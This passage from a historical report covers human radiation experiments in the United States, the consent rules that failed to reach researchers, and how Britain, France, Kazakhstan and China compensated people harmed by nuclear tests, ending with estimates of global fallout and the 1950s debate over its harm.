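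In 1944 the bomb project was about to produce plutonium in large amounts, and nobody could tell how much remained in an exposed worker's body. According to the Department of Energy, the chemist Glenn Seaborg had asked for a programme to trace plutonium through the body to be given "the very highest priority". Doctors at Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco then injected hospital patients with plutonium and measured how much they excreted, without expecting any patient to benefit.

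According to ACHRE, the evidence suggests that none of the patients injected with plutonium or uranium at Rochester knew what the doctors were doing. In Chicago, an investigator recalled telling patients that the substance "was not necessarily for the benefit of the patients", which wrongly implied that it might help them. In California, doctors compared the substance to others that doctors had used to control growth, according to a second-hand account.

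The investigators tried to limit the danger by choosing patients they expected to die before a cancer could develop. But some had been misdiagnosed, and a few were alive more than 20 years later. ACHRE could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone. In a separate experiment at Rochester, doctors injected six patients with uranium, aiming to cause the smallest damage they could detect, and reportedly did so in the sixth.

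Women who attended Vanderbilt's prenatal clinic later said that staff had described the radioactive drink as good for them or their babies. Vanderbilt researchers who traced the children in the 1960s found three cancers among them and none in a comparison group. The numbers are too small to establish the cause, but the women had taken the risk on behalf of their babies without knowing it.

Scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the studies at the Fernald school, an institution for children classed as mentally retarded. The school's letter to parents promised no change in the boys' condition "other than possible improvement", the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. The boys who took part belonged to a Science Club, which gave them special food and trips. One member, Charles Dyer, remembered getting a Mickey Mouse watch and a party at MIT. The boys' radiation doses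 were roughly what people receive from natural sources in a year, so the wrong lay in the deception and in using boys who had little else to look forward to. A state task force was more worried about a 1957 study of the thyroids of 21 other Fernald students, according to The Harvard Crimson's *a history of human guinea pigs*.

The prisoners knew they were in an experiment. They signed consent forms, took small payments and agreed to have a vasectomy at the end. But the doctor in charge in Oregon, Carl Heller, later testified that he mostly talked to them about tumours, because he did not want to frighten them with the word cancer. Even a full explanation might not have made their consent free, since prisoners have few other ways to earn money.

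The Cincinnati project grew out of military discussions, under way since 1950, about how to get human data on radiation. Brigadier General James Cooney proposed irradiating 200 healthy volunteers from the services, but the Air Force's Surgeon General opposed experiments on people. Planners then looked to patients already having radiation treatment, whom one planner called "the sole source of human data". The Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997) includes this remark and describes projects of this kind at five hospitals.

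In Cincinnati the radiologist Eugene Saenger told patients that the radiation was treatment for their cancer, and he always maintained that it was. Most of them had solid tumours, for which whole-body radiation had shown little success. He did not ask for written consent in the first five years. His team did not warn patients about nausea and vomiting, in case the warning brought on the symptoms that the Pentagon wanted to study. Reviewers in 1972 thought that radiation might have contributed to about eight deaths. Of these experiments, the one in Cincinnati has both the strongest evidence of physical harm and the best claim to have been medicine, which is why people still argue about it.

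The release at Hanford, known as the Green Run, involved no doctors. The plutonium factory normally let used reactor fuel cool for about three months before dissolving it, by which time almost all the iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days, had decayed. For this test the operators waited only 16 days, which left about a quarter of it. ACHRE's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* concludes that releases of this kind are unlikely to have harmed the public by themselves, at least where doses have been reconstructed. Hanford's ordinary operations had released far more iodine in the 1940s. Still, the operators told nobody nearby, so families drinking milk from their own cows had no chance to stop for a few weeks while the iodine decayed.

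### Consent rules from 1947 to 1953

Officials were considering consent by 1947, so it would be a mistake to excuse all this on the ground that nobody had thought of it. When the AEC took over the bomb project that January, its officials learned of the plutonium injections and reacted strongly. According to ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, the AEC kept the injections secret, evidently for reasons other than national security, and required consent in future research.

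Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, set out in two letters that year when doctors could give a patient a substance known or suspected to be harmful. There had to be a reasonable hope that it would help the patient, and he and his next of kin had to have given "complete and informed consent in writing". Shields Warren repeated these conditions to Los Alamos in March 1951.

In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted German doctors of murder and torture in the name of science, and listed ten conditions for acceptable experiments, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first was that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Consent must be free of force and deceit, and the subject must know the experiment's purpose and hazards. The Code also bars experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable someone, and lets the subject stop at any time.

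In February 1953 Charles Wilson, the new Secretary of Defense, adopted the Code's principles for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. His policy required written consent and banned the use of prisoners of war. A Pentagon lawyer had drafted a clause noting that convicts "may and have been used", but dropped it.

The plutonium programme had mostly finished before any of these rules existed. The exception was Elmer Allen, whom doctors in California injected with plutonium in July 1947, after the first AEC letter. Two physicians wrote that he had understood the experiment and agreed to it. But his own doctor was later told that the follow-up was about his treatment, so ACHRE doubts that Allen knew he could not benefit.

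Later experiments broke the AEC's rule more plainly. Between 1953 and 1957, Massachusetts General Hospital and the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory injected eleven dying patients with uranium, partly to set safety standards for workers. Nobody expected the injections to help the patients, and at least three had kidney damage when they died. One investigator testified in 1995 that he used to give patients all the information he had, but one of the eleven had arrived unconscious and the hospital never identified him.

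### Why the rules did not reach the wards

Wilson addressed his Top Secret memorandum to the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, with copies to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's research board. The day after he signed it, an official asked permission to copy it for the five committees that dealt directly with such experiments, and Wilson's office refused. The Pentagon's paper about ridding troops of superstition has the same date.

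The Army passed the policy down to at least some researchers, and its secretary asked for a lower classification so that the policy could be distributed more widely. The Department of Defense found no evidence that the policy reached working level in the Navy or Air Force, although the Navy already required volunteers and its secretary's approval for experiments on its own personnel. The agency that ran the military's share of nuclear testing had heard of the policy by November 1953, but there is no sign that anyone formally sent the agency a copy. The agency's successor paid for the Cincinnati project.

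Researchers who did see the rule could often conclude that it did not apply to them. Universities did much of the work under contract, and the Army told its contractors to treat the rule as a "non-mandatory guide". The Army issued a formal regulation in 1962 but excluded clinical research from it until 1973.

The AEC wanted doctors to take consent seriously, but it had classified the information about what went wrong in 1945, which it could have used as an example.

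Medical custom probably mattered more than any of this. Investigators generally asked healthy volunteers for consent, but in the 1940s and 1950s they commonly used patients in research without telling them. A 1946 letter about the California injections says that giving them without the patient's knowledge would not differ from the hospital's normal practice. A doctor who thinks he may decide what is best for his patients can easily come to think he may also use them in research without asking. This helps to explain the conduct of individual doctors, but it explains less about the officials, who had written down the correct rule and kept it secret.

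### How the story came out

Parts of the record were public long before the scandal. In 1986 the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, under Edward Markey, published *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, a staff report on 31 experiments involving about 695 people, and sent it to the Energy Secretary, but little happened. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, published the names and life stories of five of the plutonium patients, whom official papers had identified only by code, and these were harder to ignore than tables of doses.

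The new Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, responded by promising to open the files. Former members of the Fernald Science Club testified at a U.S. Senate (1994) hearing on 13 January 1994, and two days later Clinton appointed ACHRE's fourteen members, all private citizens. They could see secret documents, held sixteen public meetings and heard more than 200 witnesses.

ACHRE published its report in October 1995, and Clinton apologised the same day. The findings were less sensational than the 1993 headlines. ACHRE found that most tracer studies on adults had probably harmed nobody, but that some studies of children had raised their risk of thyroid cancer by more than would be acceptable today. Researchers had worked hard to keep risks low but paid little attention to consent. ACHRE judged the plutonium and uranium injections unethical, and blamed officials and investigators for failing to protect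 subjects who could not benefit from the research.

AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the panel's conclusion that the radiation probably did less damage than the secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public. That is plausible on average across thousands of experiments, but it is not true of the Cincinnati patients.

ACHRE recommended personal apologies and payment for two groups. The first was people from whom officials had withheld information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, denying them the chance to seek redress. The second was people physically injured by experiments that offered them no benefit or that doctors had falsely presented as standard care. Most people who were wronged but not injured, like the Fernald boys, belonged to neither group.

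In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million for twelve people injected with plutonium or uranium, about $400,000 each. Others sued. MIT and Quaker Oats, which had helped to fund the Fernald studies, settled for $1.85 million, the Vanderbilt mothers' case settled for $10.3 million, and the Cincinnati families received about $5.4 million. Nine of the Oregon prisoners had settled in 1979, long before the scandal, for a total of $2,215.

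## British, French and Soviet tests and how each country answered for them

The other countries that tested in the atmosphere opened their files later than the United States did, and have opened fewer of them. In Britain, the argument over the files was still going on in late 2026.

### Britain's tests in Australia

Britain had no empty region of its own where it could explode a bomb. In September 1950 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked his Australian counterpart, Robert Menzies, if Britain could use the Monte Bello Islands off the west coast, and Menzies agreed in principle without consulting his cabinet. Britain exploded its first bomb there on 3 October 1952. It tested two more at Emu Field, in the South Australian desert, in October 1953, two at Monte Bello in 1956, and seven at Maralinga, south of Emu Field, in 1956 and 1957.

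Aboriginal people lived in this desert and crossed it on foot. The authorities closed the test area to them, and when the mission at Ooldea shut in 1952, many had to move to Yalata, near the coast. One patrol officer, Walter MacDougall, was mainly responsible for finding and warning the rest across more than 100,000 square kilometres. When he protested about officials' treatment of Aboriginal people, a senior government scientist complained that he was placing "the affairs of a handful of natives above those of the British Commonwealth".

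In May 1957 soldiers at Maralinga found a family of four, the Milpuddies, camping at a crater that a bomb had left seven months earlier. The warning signs were in English, which the family could not read. The soldiers washed them and drove them to Yalata, and an officer told the men to keep quiet about it. Edie Milpuddie was pregnant, and her baby was stillborn, though nobody knows whether radiation was the cause.

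In 1984 the Australian government appointed a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, under the former judge James McClelland. It reported in 1985 that the British had fired the first Emu Field bomb in winds that their own study had shown would cause unacceptable fallout, and had not considered the people living at two settlements downwind. Aboriginal witnesses described a black mist that rolled over their camp and made them ill. The commissioners accepted that the mist was fallout and that it might have made some people temporarily ill, but found too little evidence to say whether it had caused lasting harm. They found "ignorance, incompetence and cynicism" in the arrangements for Aboriginal safety at the first Maralinga tests, and thought that if nobody had been harmed, it was by luck.

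The worst contamination came from smaller experiments with no nuclear yield. Britain ran these "minor trials" until 1963, and the last of them left about 22 kilograms of plutonium around one Maralinga firing site. In 1967 British soldiers ploughed much of the contaminated soil under. The next year Australia released Britain from most further liability, relying on a British report that nearly all the plutonium was buried in pits. In 1984 Australian scientists found that most of it was still on the surface, on land the government was about to return to its Aboriginal owners.

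In 1993 Britain made an ex gratia payment of £20 million towards a proper clean-up, without admitting legal liability. This covered less than half of the final cost of A$108 million. Australia separately paid the traditional owners, the Maralinga Tjarutja, A$13.5 million for the loss and contamination of their land. Australia's legal position was weak because it had relied on Britain's word when it released Britain from liability in 1968.

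### The servicemen on Christmas Island

In 1957 and 1958 Britain exploded nine bombs in the Pacific, three near Malden Island and six at Christmas Island, now called Kiritimati. About 250 villagers lived on Christmas Island, alongside thousands of servicemen, many of them conscripts. HeadTopics' *UK opens inquiry into nuclear test veterans after decades of denial* recounts how John Morris, a teenager in a shirt and shorts, faced away from a hydrogen bomb explosion there and saw the bones of his hands through his skin.

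Britain had started with stricter rules. The *Nuclear Test Veterans Records Exercise Phase 1 Report* was written by historians at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), whose predecessor built the bombs and advised on safety. It says the orders for the 1952 test required everyone to wear a film badge at all times. Officers were to enter each man's total dose in his medical history, and in his pay book if he was in the Navy or Army, and let him see it if he wished. But in June 1957 an Air Ministry doctor wrote that no such record was available for RAF men at earlier trials.

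By then the scientists had also decided to give badges only to people who might enter contaminated areas, because most badges at earlier tests had recorded nothing. In July 1958 the commander at Christmas Island, Air Vice-Marshal John Grandy, confirmed the policy, although two of the next four bombs would hang from balloons over the island itself. His staff instead monitored background radiation across the island, and he called the readings "a communal film badge". The method was reasonable for radiation from outside the body if the instruments were in the right places. Like the American badges, it did not measure radioactive material a man breathed in or ate, and it gave him no record of his own exposure.

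Officials also argued over blood tests. AWE's predecessor wanted more of them, partly as a baseline for judging later damages claims. RAF doctors replied that blood counts were no legal safeguard and were "scientifically worthless done under Service conditions", and thought it "immoral" to do them. *The Nuclear Test Veteran Record Discovery Exercise*, an RAF study by the Air Historical Branch, quotes this exchange and adds that most of the RAF men at the 1958 tests never had a blood count.

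### Ministry of Defence v AB

In the 2000s, 1,011 veterans and relatives sued the Ministry of Defence. English law normally gives injured people three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, that their injury was significant and that the defendant's actions might have caused it. Many of the veterans had been ill for decades and had long blamed the tests. Their lawyers argued that a belief without scientific support was not knowledge, and that the first such support was a 2007 New Zealand study, which found more chromosome damage in 50 veterans of the Pacific tests than in a comparison group.

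The High Court let ten test cases go ahead in 2009, but the Court of Appeal stopped nine of them the next year. In March 2012, in *Ministry of Defence v AB*, the Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal by four votes to three. The majority held that a man has the knowledge that starts the time limit once he believes, with good enough reason to start preparing a claim, that the tests caused his illness. They added that a man who has already sued can hardly claim to lack that knowledge. The majority could still have waived the time limit, but they refused because they thought the veterans had no real prospect of proving that radiation had caused their illnesses.

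The minority thought that the time limit for suing should not run while a claimant had no scientific basis for believing that radiation had caused his illness. Their view suits illnesses like these better, because a veteran who sued in the 1980s would have lost for lack of evidence, and one who waited for the evidence was out of time. But the majority had good reason to doubt that the claims could be proved, since each man would have had to show that radiation had probably caused his own cancer, which is almost impossible at low doses.

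The only remaining option was the war pension, which any veteran can claim for an illness caused by service. A veteran who claims more than seven years after leaving the forces must produce reliable evidence that raises a reasonable doubt in his favour, a much lower standard of proof than the courts apply. The ministry has usually rejected test veterans' claims, arguing that no fallout reached them.

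Recognition came a little more easily. According to the campaign group LABRATS, cited by Paul in *Hundreds more nuclear test veterans to be honoured with medals*, a government committee advised against a medal in 2020 because it thought the men had not faced enough risk. Ministers created one in 2022 and expected 22,000 people to be eligible. Nearly 5,000 had received it by November 2024, according to the government notice *More British veterans to receive medal commemorating their nuclear service*. Fiji, which had sent soldiers to Christmas Island, paid its 24 surviving veterans in 2015 and said it would not wait for Britain.

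### The missing records and the 2014 draft

Veterans wanted the results of their blood and urine tests, which they hoped would prove they had been exposed to radiation. In 2018 Tobias Ellwood, then a defence minister, told Parliament that the Ministry of Defence could find no information about such tests. In September 2026 he said he had unknowingly misled Parliament. Wilson (2026), in *Ministry of Defence withheld information about nuclear test veterans’ records, ex-minister claims*, quotes him calling the affair "an absolute cover-up". The ministry replied that it had searched extensively and published everything it found.

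The search had found few surviving medical records. The RAF's historians sampled 316 men and found medical records for 65, of which 34 contained blood counts. They also learned that staff had destroyed six of the sampled files by mistake in 2023. LABRATS says the Navy's study confirmed that at least 47 records in its sample had been destroyed, ten of them in 2025, while the search was under way. AWE found medical records for 129 of its 815 civilian participants.

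These losses show carelessness over many years, and the most recent are hard to forgive. They are weaker evidence of a plan to hide harm, and the records might have proved less than the veterans hope. A blood count reveals radiation only at doses near those that cause radiation sickness. Urine tests are more useful because they can detect radioactive material inside the body, but AWE found only scattered cases of such testing. For example, after the 1952 test, doctors measured the radioactivity in the urine of men who had walked about a contaminated island without respirators.

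In 1993 AWE compiled its monitoring data into the Clare report, which the government relied on when it said that no fallout had landed on inhabited parts of Christmas Island. Government scientists reviewed the same data in 2014 and called the report "incomplete and, in some cases, factually inaccurate". The reviewers' draft stayed secret until early 2026. In *What a secret report reveals about British nuclear weapons tests*, Hill and Hogg (2026) write that the draft records contamination in fish and, after explosions, radiation readings of up to seven times the normal background. They think this is more than enough to raise the reasonable doubt required for a war pension.

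Even a full year at seven times the background level would have given a man a small dose, about 7 milligrays, based on the 1 milligray a year that Simon, Bouville and Land give for natural sources outside the body. The draft therefore supports the veterans more on whether there was fallout than on how much harm it did. But the ministry had made the existence of fallout decisive by telling courts and pension tribunals that there was none. The minister responsible for veterans, Louise Sandher-Jones, said in an answer published by the MP Julian Lewis (2026) that she had first heard of the "unfinished draft" in December 2025.

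On 24 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an independent panel under James Jones, a retired bishop who had led the inquiry into the Hillsborough football stadium disaster. 10 Downing Street's *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long for the* promises an interim report by the 75th anniversary of the first British test, in October 2027. It also moves work on the veterans' memorial, education and research from the Ministry of Defence, the department the veterans accuse, to the prime minister's office. According to LBC's *Panel on nuclear weapons testing will establish truth, Andy Burnham insists*, the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, refused to say whether an apology or compensation would follow. But when asked if there had been a cover-up, he answered, "If it looks like a duck, quacks like a duck."

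### France in the Sahara and Polynesia

France exploded 17 bombs in Algeria between 1960 and 1966. The first four were in the atmosphere, near Reggane. The other 13 were in tunnels under a mountain at In Ecker. Most of these took place after Algeria became independent in July 1962, under a peace agreement that let France keep its Saharan test sites for five years.

The explosion in the Béryl test of 1 May 1962 was supposed to be contained inside the mountain, but the tunnel's seal failed. Molten rock and a radioactive cloud burst out in front of spectators, including two ministers. People fled, some without masks. Official estimates later put the doses of about 100 people above 50 millisieverts, and those of nine soldiers at about 600. One of the ministers, Gaston Palewski, blamed Béryl for the leukaemia that killed him in 1984.

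Between 1966 and 1996 France carried out 193 tests, including safety trials, at Moruroa and Fangataufa in French Polynesia. France moved the tests underground in 1975, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the World Court. Officials assured Polynesians that the tests were clean. The cloud from a test called Centaure, on 17 July 1974, stayed lower than forecast, and the wind carried it to Tahiti. It took about two days to arrive, which gave the authorities time to warn people to stay indoors and avoid rainwater, but they issued no warning.

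### The Morin law and its threshold

For decades the French government denied that the tests had harmed anyone. In 2010 parliament passed a compensation law, known as the Morin law after the defence minister. Claimants had to show that they had been in a specified area during a specified period and had one of the listed diseases, of which there are now 23. The law then presumed that the tests had caused the disease, but not if the risk attributable to them was "negligible".

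The compensation committee, CIVEN, judged claims by the probability of causation, the estimated chance that the exposure caused a person's disease. It called the risk negligible if that chance was below 1 percent. Studies of the Japanese bomb survivors suggest that a dose of one sievert raises the rate of solid cancers by very roughly half. Under the linear no-threshold model, 5 millisieverts then raises it by a quarter of 1 percent, and a typical claimant would need about 20 millisieverts to reach the 1 percent limit. Hardly any civilians in Polynesia had received that much. In its first years the committee accepted about 2 percent of claims.

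Parliament deleted the "negligible risk" clause in February 2017. Without it, nearly everyone who met the three conditions would have qualified, so at the end of 2018 parliament let the committee reject a claim if it could establish that the person had received less than 1 millisievert a year from the tests. This is the usual limit for the public's exposure to artificial radiation and has no special medical meaning. According to the deputy Mereana Reid Arbelot in Tahiti Infos' *Nucléaire* (2026), committee members admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that it was an administrative threshold that helped them sort the files.

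The new threshold made the outcome depend on who had calculated the dose. CIVEN relied on estimates that the French atomic energy commission (CEA) had published in 2006. In *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests in Polynesia* (2022), Sébastien Philippe, Sonya Schoenberger and Nabil Ahmed studied declassified military records and simulated the path of the Centaure cloud. They concluded that the CEA had underestimated some doses by a factor of two or more, and that about 110,000 people, roughly 90% of the population at the time, could have received more than 1 millisievert in a year.

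The CEA objected that experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency had reviewed its own reconstruction, and that the higher figures depended on assumptions about how people had lived, such as how much rainwater they drank. The objection is fair, since nobody can now measure what a family in Tahiti drank in July 1974, but it applies equally to the CEA's assumptions. Both teams estimated doses on Tahiti of a few millisieverts or less, so close to the threshold that a modest change in one assumption decides the claims of tens of thousands of people.

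### The French reform of 2026

In July 2021 President Macron said in Tahiti that France owed Polynesia a debt, though he did not apologise. Four years later a parliamentary inquiry that had heard 126 witnesses made 45 recommendations, including a formal request for forgiveness and the end of the 1-millisievert threshold, according to Tahiti Infos' *Commission d'enquête sur les essais* (2025).

Reid Arbelot, who wrote the inquiry's report, and Didier Le Gac, who chaired the inquiry, turned its compensation proposals into a bill. Both houses approved versions of it with no votes against. In November 2026 the government tried to amend the bill, which would have sent it back to the Senate. According to Reid Arbelot, the government offered 55 million euros instead. The deputies refused and passed the bill unchanged on 1 December.

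Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* sets out the new rules. CIVEN can no longer use an estimated dose to reject someone who meets the conditions of place, time and disease. Relatives can claim for their own losses, rejected claimants have six years to reapply, and the state will repay what health insurers spent on the recognised illnesses. For the years of atmospheric testing, claimants must have spent at least six months in Polynesia. The Senate added this condition to exclude tourists, but Le Gac pointed out that it could also exclude soldiers who came for a single series of tests.

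The defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, objected that the state would be paying sick people for risks they had never faced, and put the cost at at least 2.3 billion euros (Tahiti Infos, *Essais nucléaires*, 2026). She is right that most of the money will go to people whose cancers had other causes. A study of Polynesian thyroid cancers attributed about 2 percent of them to fallout. Reid Arbelot has said that radiation caused 12 to 15 of every 100 cancers, but that would require average doses of around 300 millisieverts, far above any dose reconstructed for Tahiti.

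Her better argument, which does not depend on the number, is that the state knowingly risked other people's health and should pay when harm results. Since nobody can identify the victims, a scheme must either pay too many people or refuse some whom the tests made ill. On her view the state should bear the cost of those errors, even though the taxpayers who fund it did not choose the tests either.

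Algeria gains less because the areas that qualify stay the same, although the threshold ends there too. Very few Algerians have ever received compensation. Tahiti Infos' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Arbelot pour faciliter l'indemnisation des victimes* (2026) reports that Maxime Laisney, a left-wing deputy, called the boundaries vague and too narrow. It also quotes the Green deputy Dominique Voynet's complaint that the bill "treats bodies, but not places".

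### Semipalatinsk and Totskoye

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949 on the steppe west of Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and carried out 456 explosions there over the next 40 years, most of them underground. It did not warn the villages downwind of the first test, where people went on grazing their animals and drinking the milk. Before its first thermonuclear test in August 1953, the army moved many villagers away. Survivors from the village of Karaul say the army left about 40 men behind.

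In 1957 the Soviet health authorities opened a clinic in the city of Semipalatinsk to study the effects of the tests. They called it Anti-Brucellosis Dispensary No. 4, a plausible name in a herding region because people catch brucellosis from livestock. Its doctors followed about 20,000 people, roughly half of them from exposed villages, and sent their findings to Moscow in secret. Unlike the islanders in Project 4.1, the patients did not know that their doctors were interested in radiation, so they could not connect an illness with the tests or decide to move away. When the clinic closed as the Soviet Union broke up, officials destroyed some of the files and took others to Moscow, but a Kazakh research institute inherited some and still uses them.

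The Soviet army also exposed its own soldiers. On 14 September 1954, near Totskoye in the southern Urals, Marshal Zhukov had a 40-kiloton bomb dropped in front of about 45,000 troops, who then fought a mock battle, some of them close to the point beneath the explosion. The bomb exploded about 350 metres above the ground. By UNSCEAR's formula, the fireball from a 40-kiloton bomb touches the ground only if the bomb explodes below about 240 metres, so local fallout was probably much lighter than from a tower test in Nevada. The ground directly underneath would still have been radioactive. The men had to promise silence for 25 years, and few records of their doses have come to light.

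### The protest that helped close the site

In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from underground tests at Semipalatinsk. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was due to read his poems on live television, instead used the time to call a public meeting against the tests. Thousands came, and the movement they founded was called Nevada–Semipalatinsk in solidarity with American protesters. It eventually had more than two million supporters, according to Kazinform, the Kazakh news agency. Miners threatened to strike. The Soviet government cancelled most of the tests it had planned for that year and carried out the last one in October.

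Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site by decree on 29 August 1991, a week after a failed coup in Moscow had wrecked the authority of the Soviet leadership. The movement could hardly have succeeded under Stalin or Khrushchev, and the collapse of the Soviet state helped it. Still, people living downwind had helped to stop the tests, which the residents of Utah and the Marshall Islanders never managed to do. They were able to because censorship had loosened enough for them to learn of a leak within days.

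The new country inherited the victims, and in December 1992 it passed a law to compensate them. The law divides the region into five zones by estimated risk and makes a single payment for each year of residence between 1949 and 1990. Someone who lived in the worst zone for the whole period gets about 115 times an official index used for benefits:

(17 × 5.23) + (25 × 1.05) ≈ 115

At the 2026 value of the index this is about 500,000 tenge, or roughly 1,000 US dollars for 42 years. Recipients also get medical benefits, extra paid leave and earlier pensions. They first need a certificate, and officials told Kazinform that many people cannot find documents to prove where they lived. Senator Bibigul Zheksenbay said in 2026 that officials had for years spoken of more than a million victims without knowing how many people had received a dose or were still alive, Kazinform reported. Russia recognises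 the soldiers of Totskoye as veterans of "special-risk units" but has not compensated Kazakhstan.

### Lop Nur

China tested at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang, in the atmosphere until 1980 and underground until 1996. It has never let independent researchers examine the site's records or the health of the people downwind, many of them Uyghurs. The Japanese physicist Jun Takada estimated in 2009 that fallout had killed about 190,000 people, but he extrapolated from measurements in Kazakhstan, so the figure is little more than a guess. In 2008 the Chinese government said it was paying subsidies to former soldiers and civilian staff who had taken part in the tests, but it has announced nothing similar for residents.

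### Who qualifies and what they get

Kazakhstan pays people who lived with the risk, including those who never fell ill, so each receives very little. France pays only those who fell ill, but compensates them for all their losses. Britain has no scheme specifically for test veterans, according to WPXI's *UK nuclear test veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry into Cold War*, and treats their claims like those of any other former serviceman. Australia has offered its test participants free health care for any illness since 2017.

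| Scheme | Who qualifies | What they must prove | What it pays | How many have received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: war pension | Any veteran with an illness linked to service | For late claims, reliable evidence raising a reasonable doubt that service caused the illness | Pension or lump sum according to disability | No separate count for test veterans |
| Australia: health care | Australian test participants, and some civilians who were in the test areas | Presence at the place and time | Free treatment for all conditions | No count comparable with the other schemes |
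| France: Morin law until the 2026 reform | People in listed areas and periods with one of 23 diseases | Place, time and disease; the committee could reject doses below 1 millisievert a year | Full compensation, assessed case by case | 230 people in 2025, from 45 percent of the claims examined that met the three conditions |
| France: Morin law as amended in December 2026 | The same, with at least six months in Polynesia for 1966–1974; also relatives for their own losses | Place, time and disease only | The same, plus repayment of health insurers | None when parliament passed it; one deputy expected about 13,000 potential claims |
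| Kazakhstan: 1992 law | Residents of five risk zones, 1949–1990, sick or not | Residence, from documents | One payment, at most about 1,000 dollars, plus benefits | No reliable count; officials speak of more than a million victims |

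## Global fallout and other experiments on the whole planet

None of these schemes covers people who received only worldwide fallout, a group that included nearly everyone alive in the 1950s and 1960s. Most of that fallout came from bombs of more than a megaton, which produced over 90 percent of the fission energy in all atmospheric tests.

### A small dose for everyone

In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, UNSCEAR estimated the world's average dose from the tests for each year since 1945. The table gives some of them in microsieverts (thousandths of a millisievert). For comparison, UNSCEAR now puts the dose from natural background radiation at about 3.0 millisieverts a year, according to ARPANSA's *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026).

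| Year | Average dose from tests (microsieverts) | Share of natural background |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 16 | 0.5% |
| 1958 | 60 | 2.0% |
| 1960 | 19 | 0.6% |
| 1962 | 110 | 3.7% |
| 1963 | 113 | 3.8% |
| 1964 | 69 | 2.3% |
| 1980 | 11 | 0.4% |
| 1999 | 5.5 | 0.2% |

The dose fell after 1958 because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing that autumn. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. In two years they exploded 176 bombs with a combined yield of 264 megatons, according to *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022). That is 60 percent of the yield of all atmospheric tests. The dose peaked in 1963, after those tests ended, because debris was still falling from the stratosphere. Most tests took place north of the equator, and the average dose peaked at 130 microsieverts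 in the northern hemisphere and about 60 in the southern.

From 1945 to 1999, nuclear tests gave the average person a radiation dose of about 1 millisievert, roughly what natural background radiation gives in four months. UNSCEAR expects the total dose to reach about 3.5 millisieverts per person over all time, and people living after 2200 will receive more than 60 percent of it.

This long tail comes from carbon-14, which has a half-life of about 5,700 years. The tests roughly doubled its proportion in the air, but von Hippel puts the increase in the earth's total stock at only about 2 percent. Most natural carbon-14 is in the deep ocean, whereas carbon-14 from the tests went straight into the atmosphere, where plants took it up and people ate it. Much of it has since passed into the sea.

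### A secret estimate in 1947

In March 1947, before anyone had a hydrogen bomb, the Los Alamos physicist Frederick Reines wrote a classified note on worldwide fallout, *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*. He was also studying whether the United States could test nuclear weapons safely at home. Reines (1947) calculated how many Nagasaki-type bombs would raise radiation to various levels over the whole earth, assuming that the debris mixed evenly through the air, and found that killing everyone would take roughly one bomb per person.

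He also worked out how many bombs would expose people to as much radiation as they already receive from cosmic rays. But he said it was not clear that even so low a dose "has negligible effect on humans", because cosmic rays affect the mutation rate of fruit flies and so might affect people too.

Reines counted only gamma rays from outside the body, so he missed strontium in food. The bombs he had in mind were also hundreds of times smaller than those of the 1950s. But he had already identified the question of whether a dose as small as the dose from natural radiation could be treated as harmless, which physicists would argue about in public ten years later.

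### Sakharov's 10,000 victims per megaton

The public argument began with the Bravo test in 1954, when the illness of the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew alarmed Japan. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, and in 1955 the UN General Assembly set up UNSCEAR to assess the danger. Edward Teller persuaded President Eisenhower that continued testing would produce "virtually clean weapons", which would get nearly all their energy from fusion and leave little fallout.

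In December 1957 the Soviet physicist Ovsei Leipunskii pointed out that fusion bombs also release neutrons, which make carbon-14. His article apparently alerted Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, estimated the number of victims as follows:

- Cosmic rays also make carbon-14, at a known rate, and produce a known level of radioactivity in living things. By comparison with them, the carbon-14 from one megaton would give each person 0.00075 roentgens, added up over the thousands of years it takes to decay.
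- He assumed that an average of 30 billion people would be alive during that time.
- He assumed that each roentgen would seriously harm 3 people in 10,000, one through hereditary disease and two through cancer and other effects.

Multiplying these gives about 6,600 victims per megaton. He added half as many again for strontium-90 and caesium-137, making roughly 10,000 per megaton and 500,000 for the 50 megatons he thought had been exploded so far. (The real total by the end of 1957 was about 95 megatons, von Hippel notes.)

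In the United States, the Nobel-winning chemist Linus Pauling reached a similar result. He estimated that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with serious defects, or about 1,800 per megaton. Sakharov's figure for hereditary disease alone was 2,200 per megaton. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Two years later a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of those who had helped him collect the signatures, and he refused.

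Later evidence suggests that both men overestimated hereditary disease and that Sakharov underestimated cancer. Von Hippel's recalculation with modern risk figures gives a total of the same order of magnitude, so the errors largely cancel out.

### Teller and the extra ounce

Teller answered in *Life* magazine in February 1958 that worldwide fallout was "as dangerous to human health as being one ounce overweight", according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). He and others, including the AEC commissioner Willard Libby, said that a luminous watch dial gave off ten times as much radiation as fallout did.

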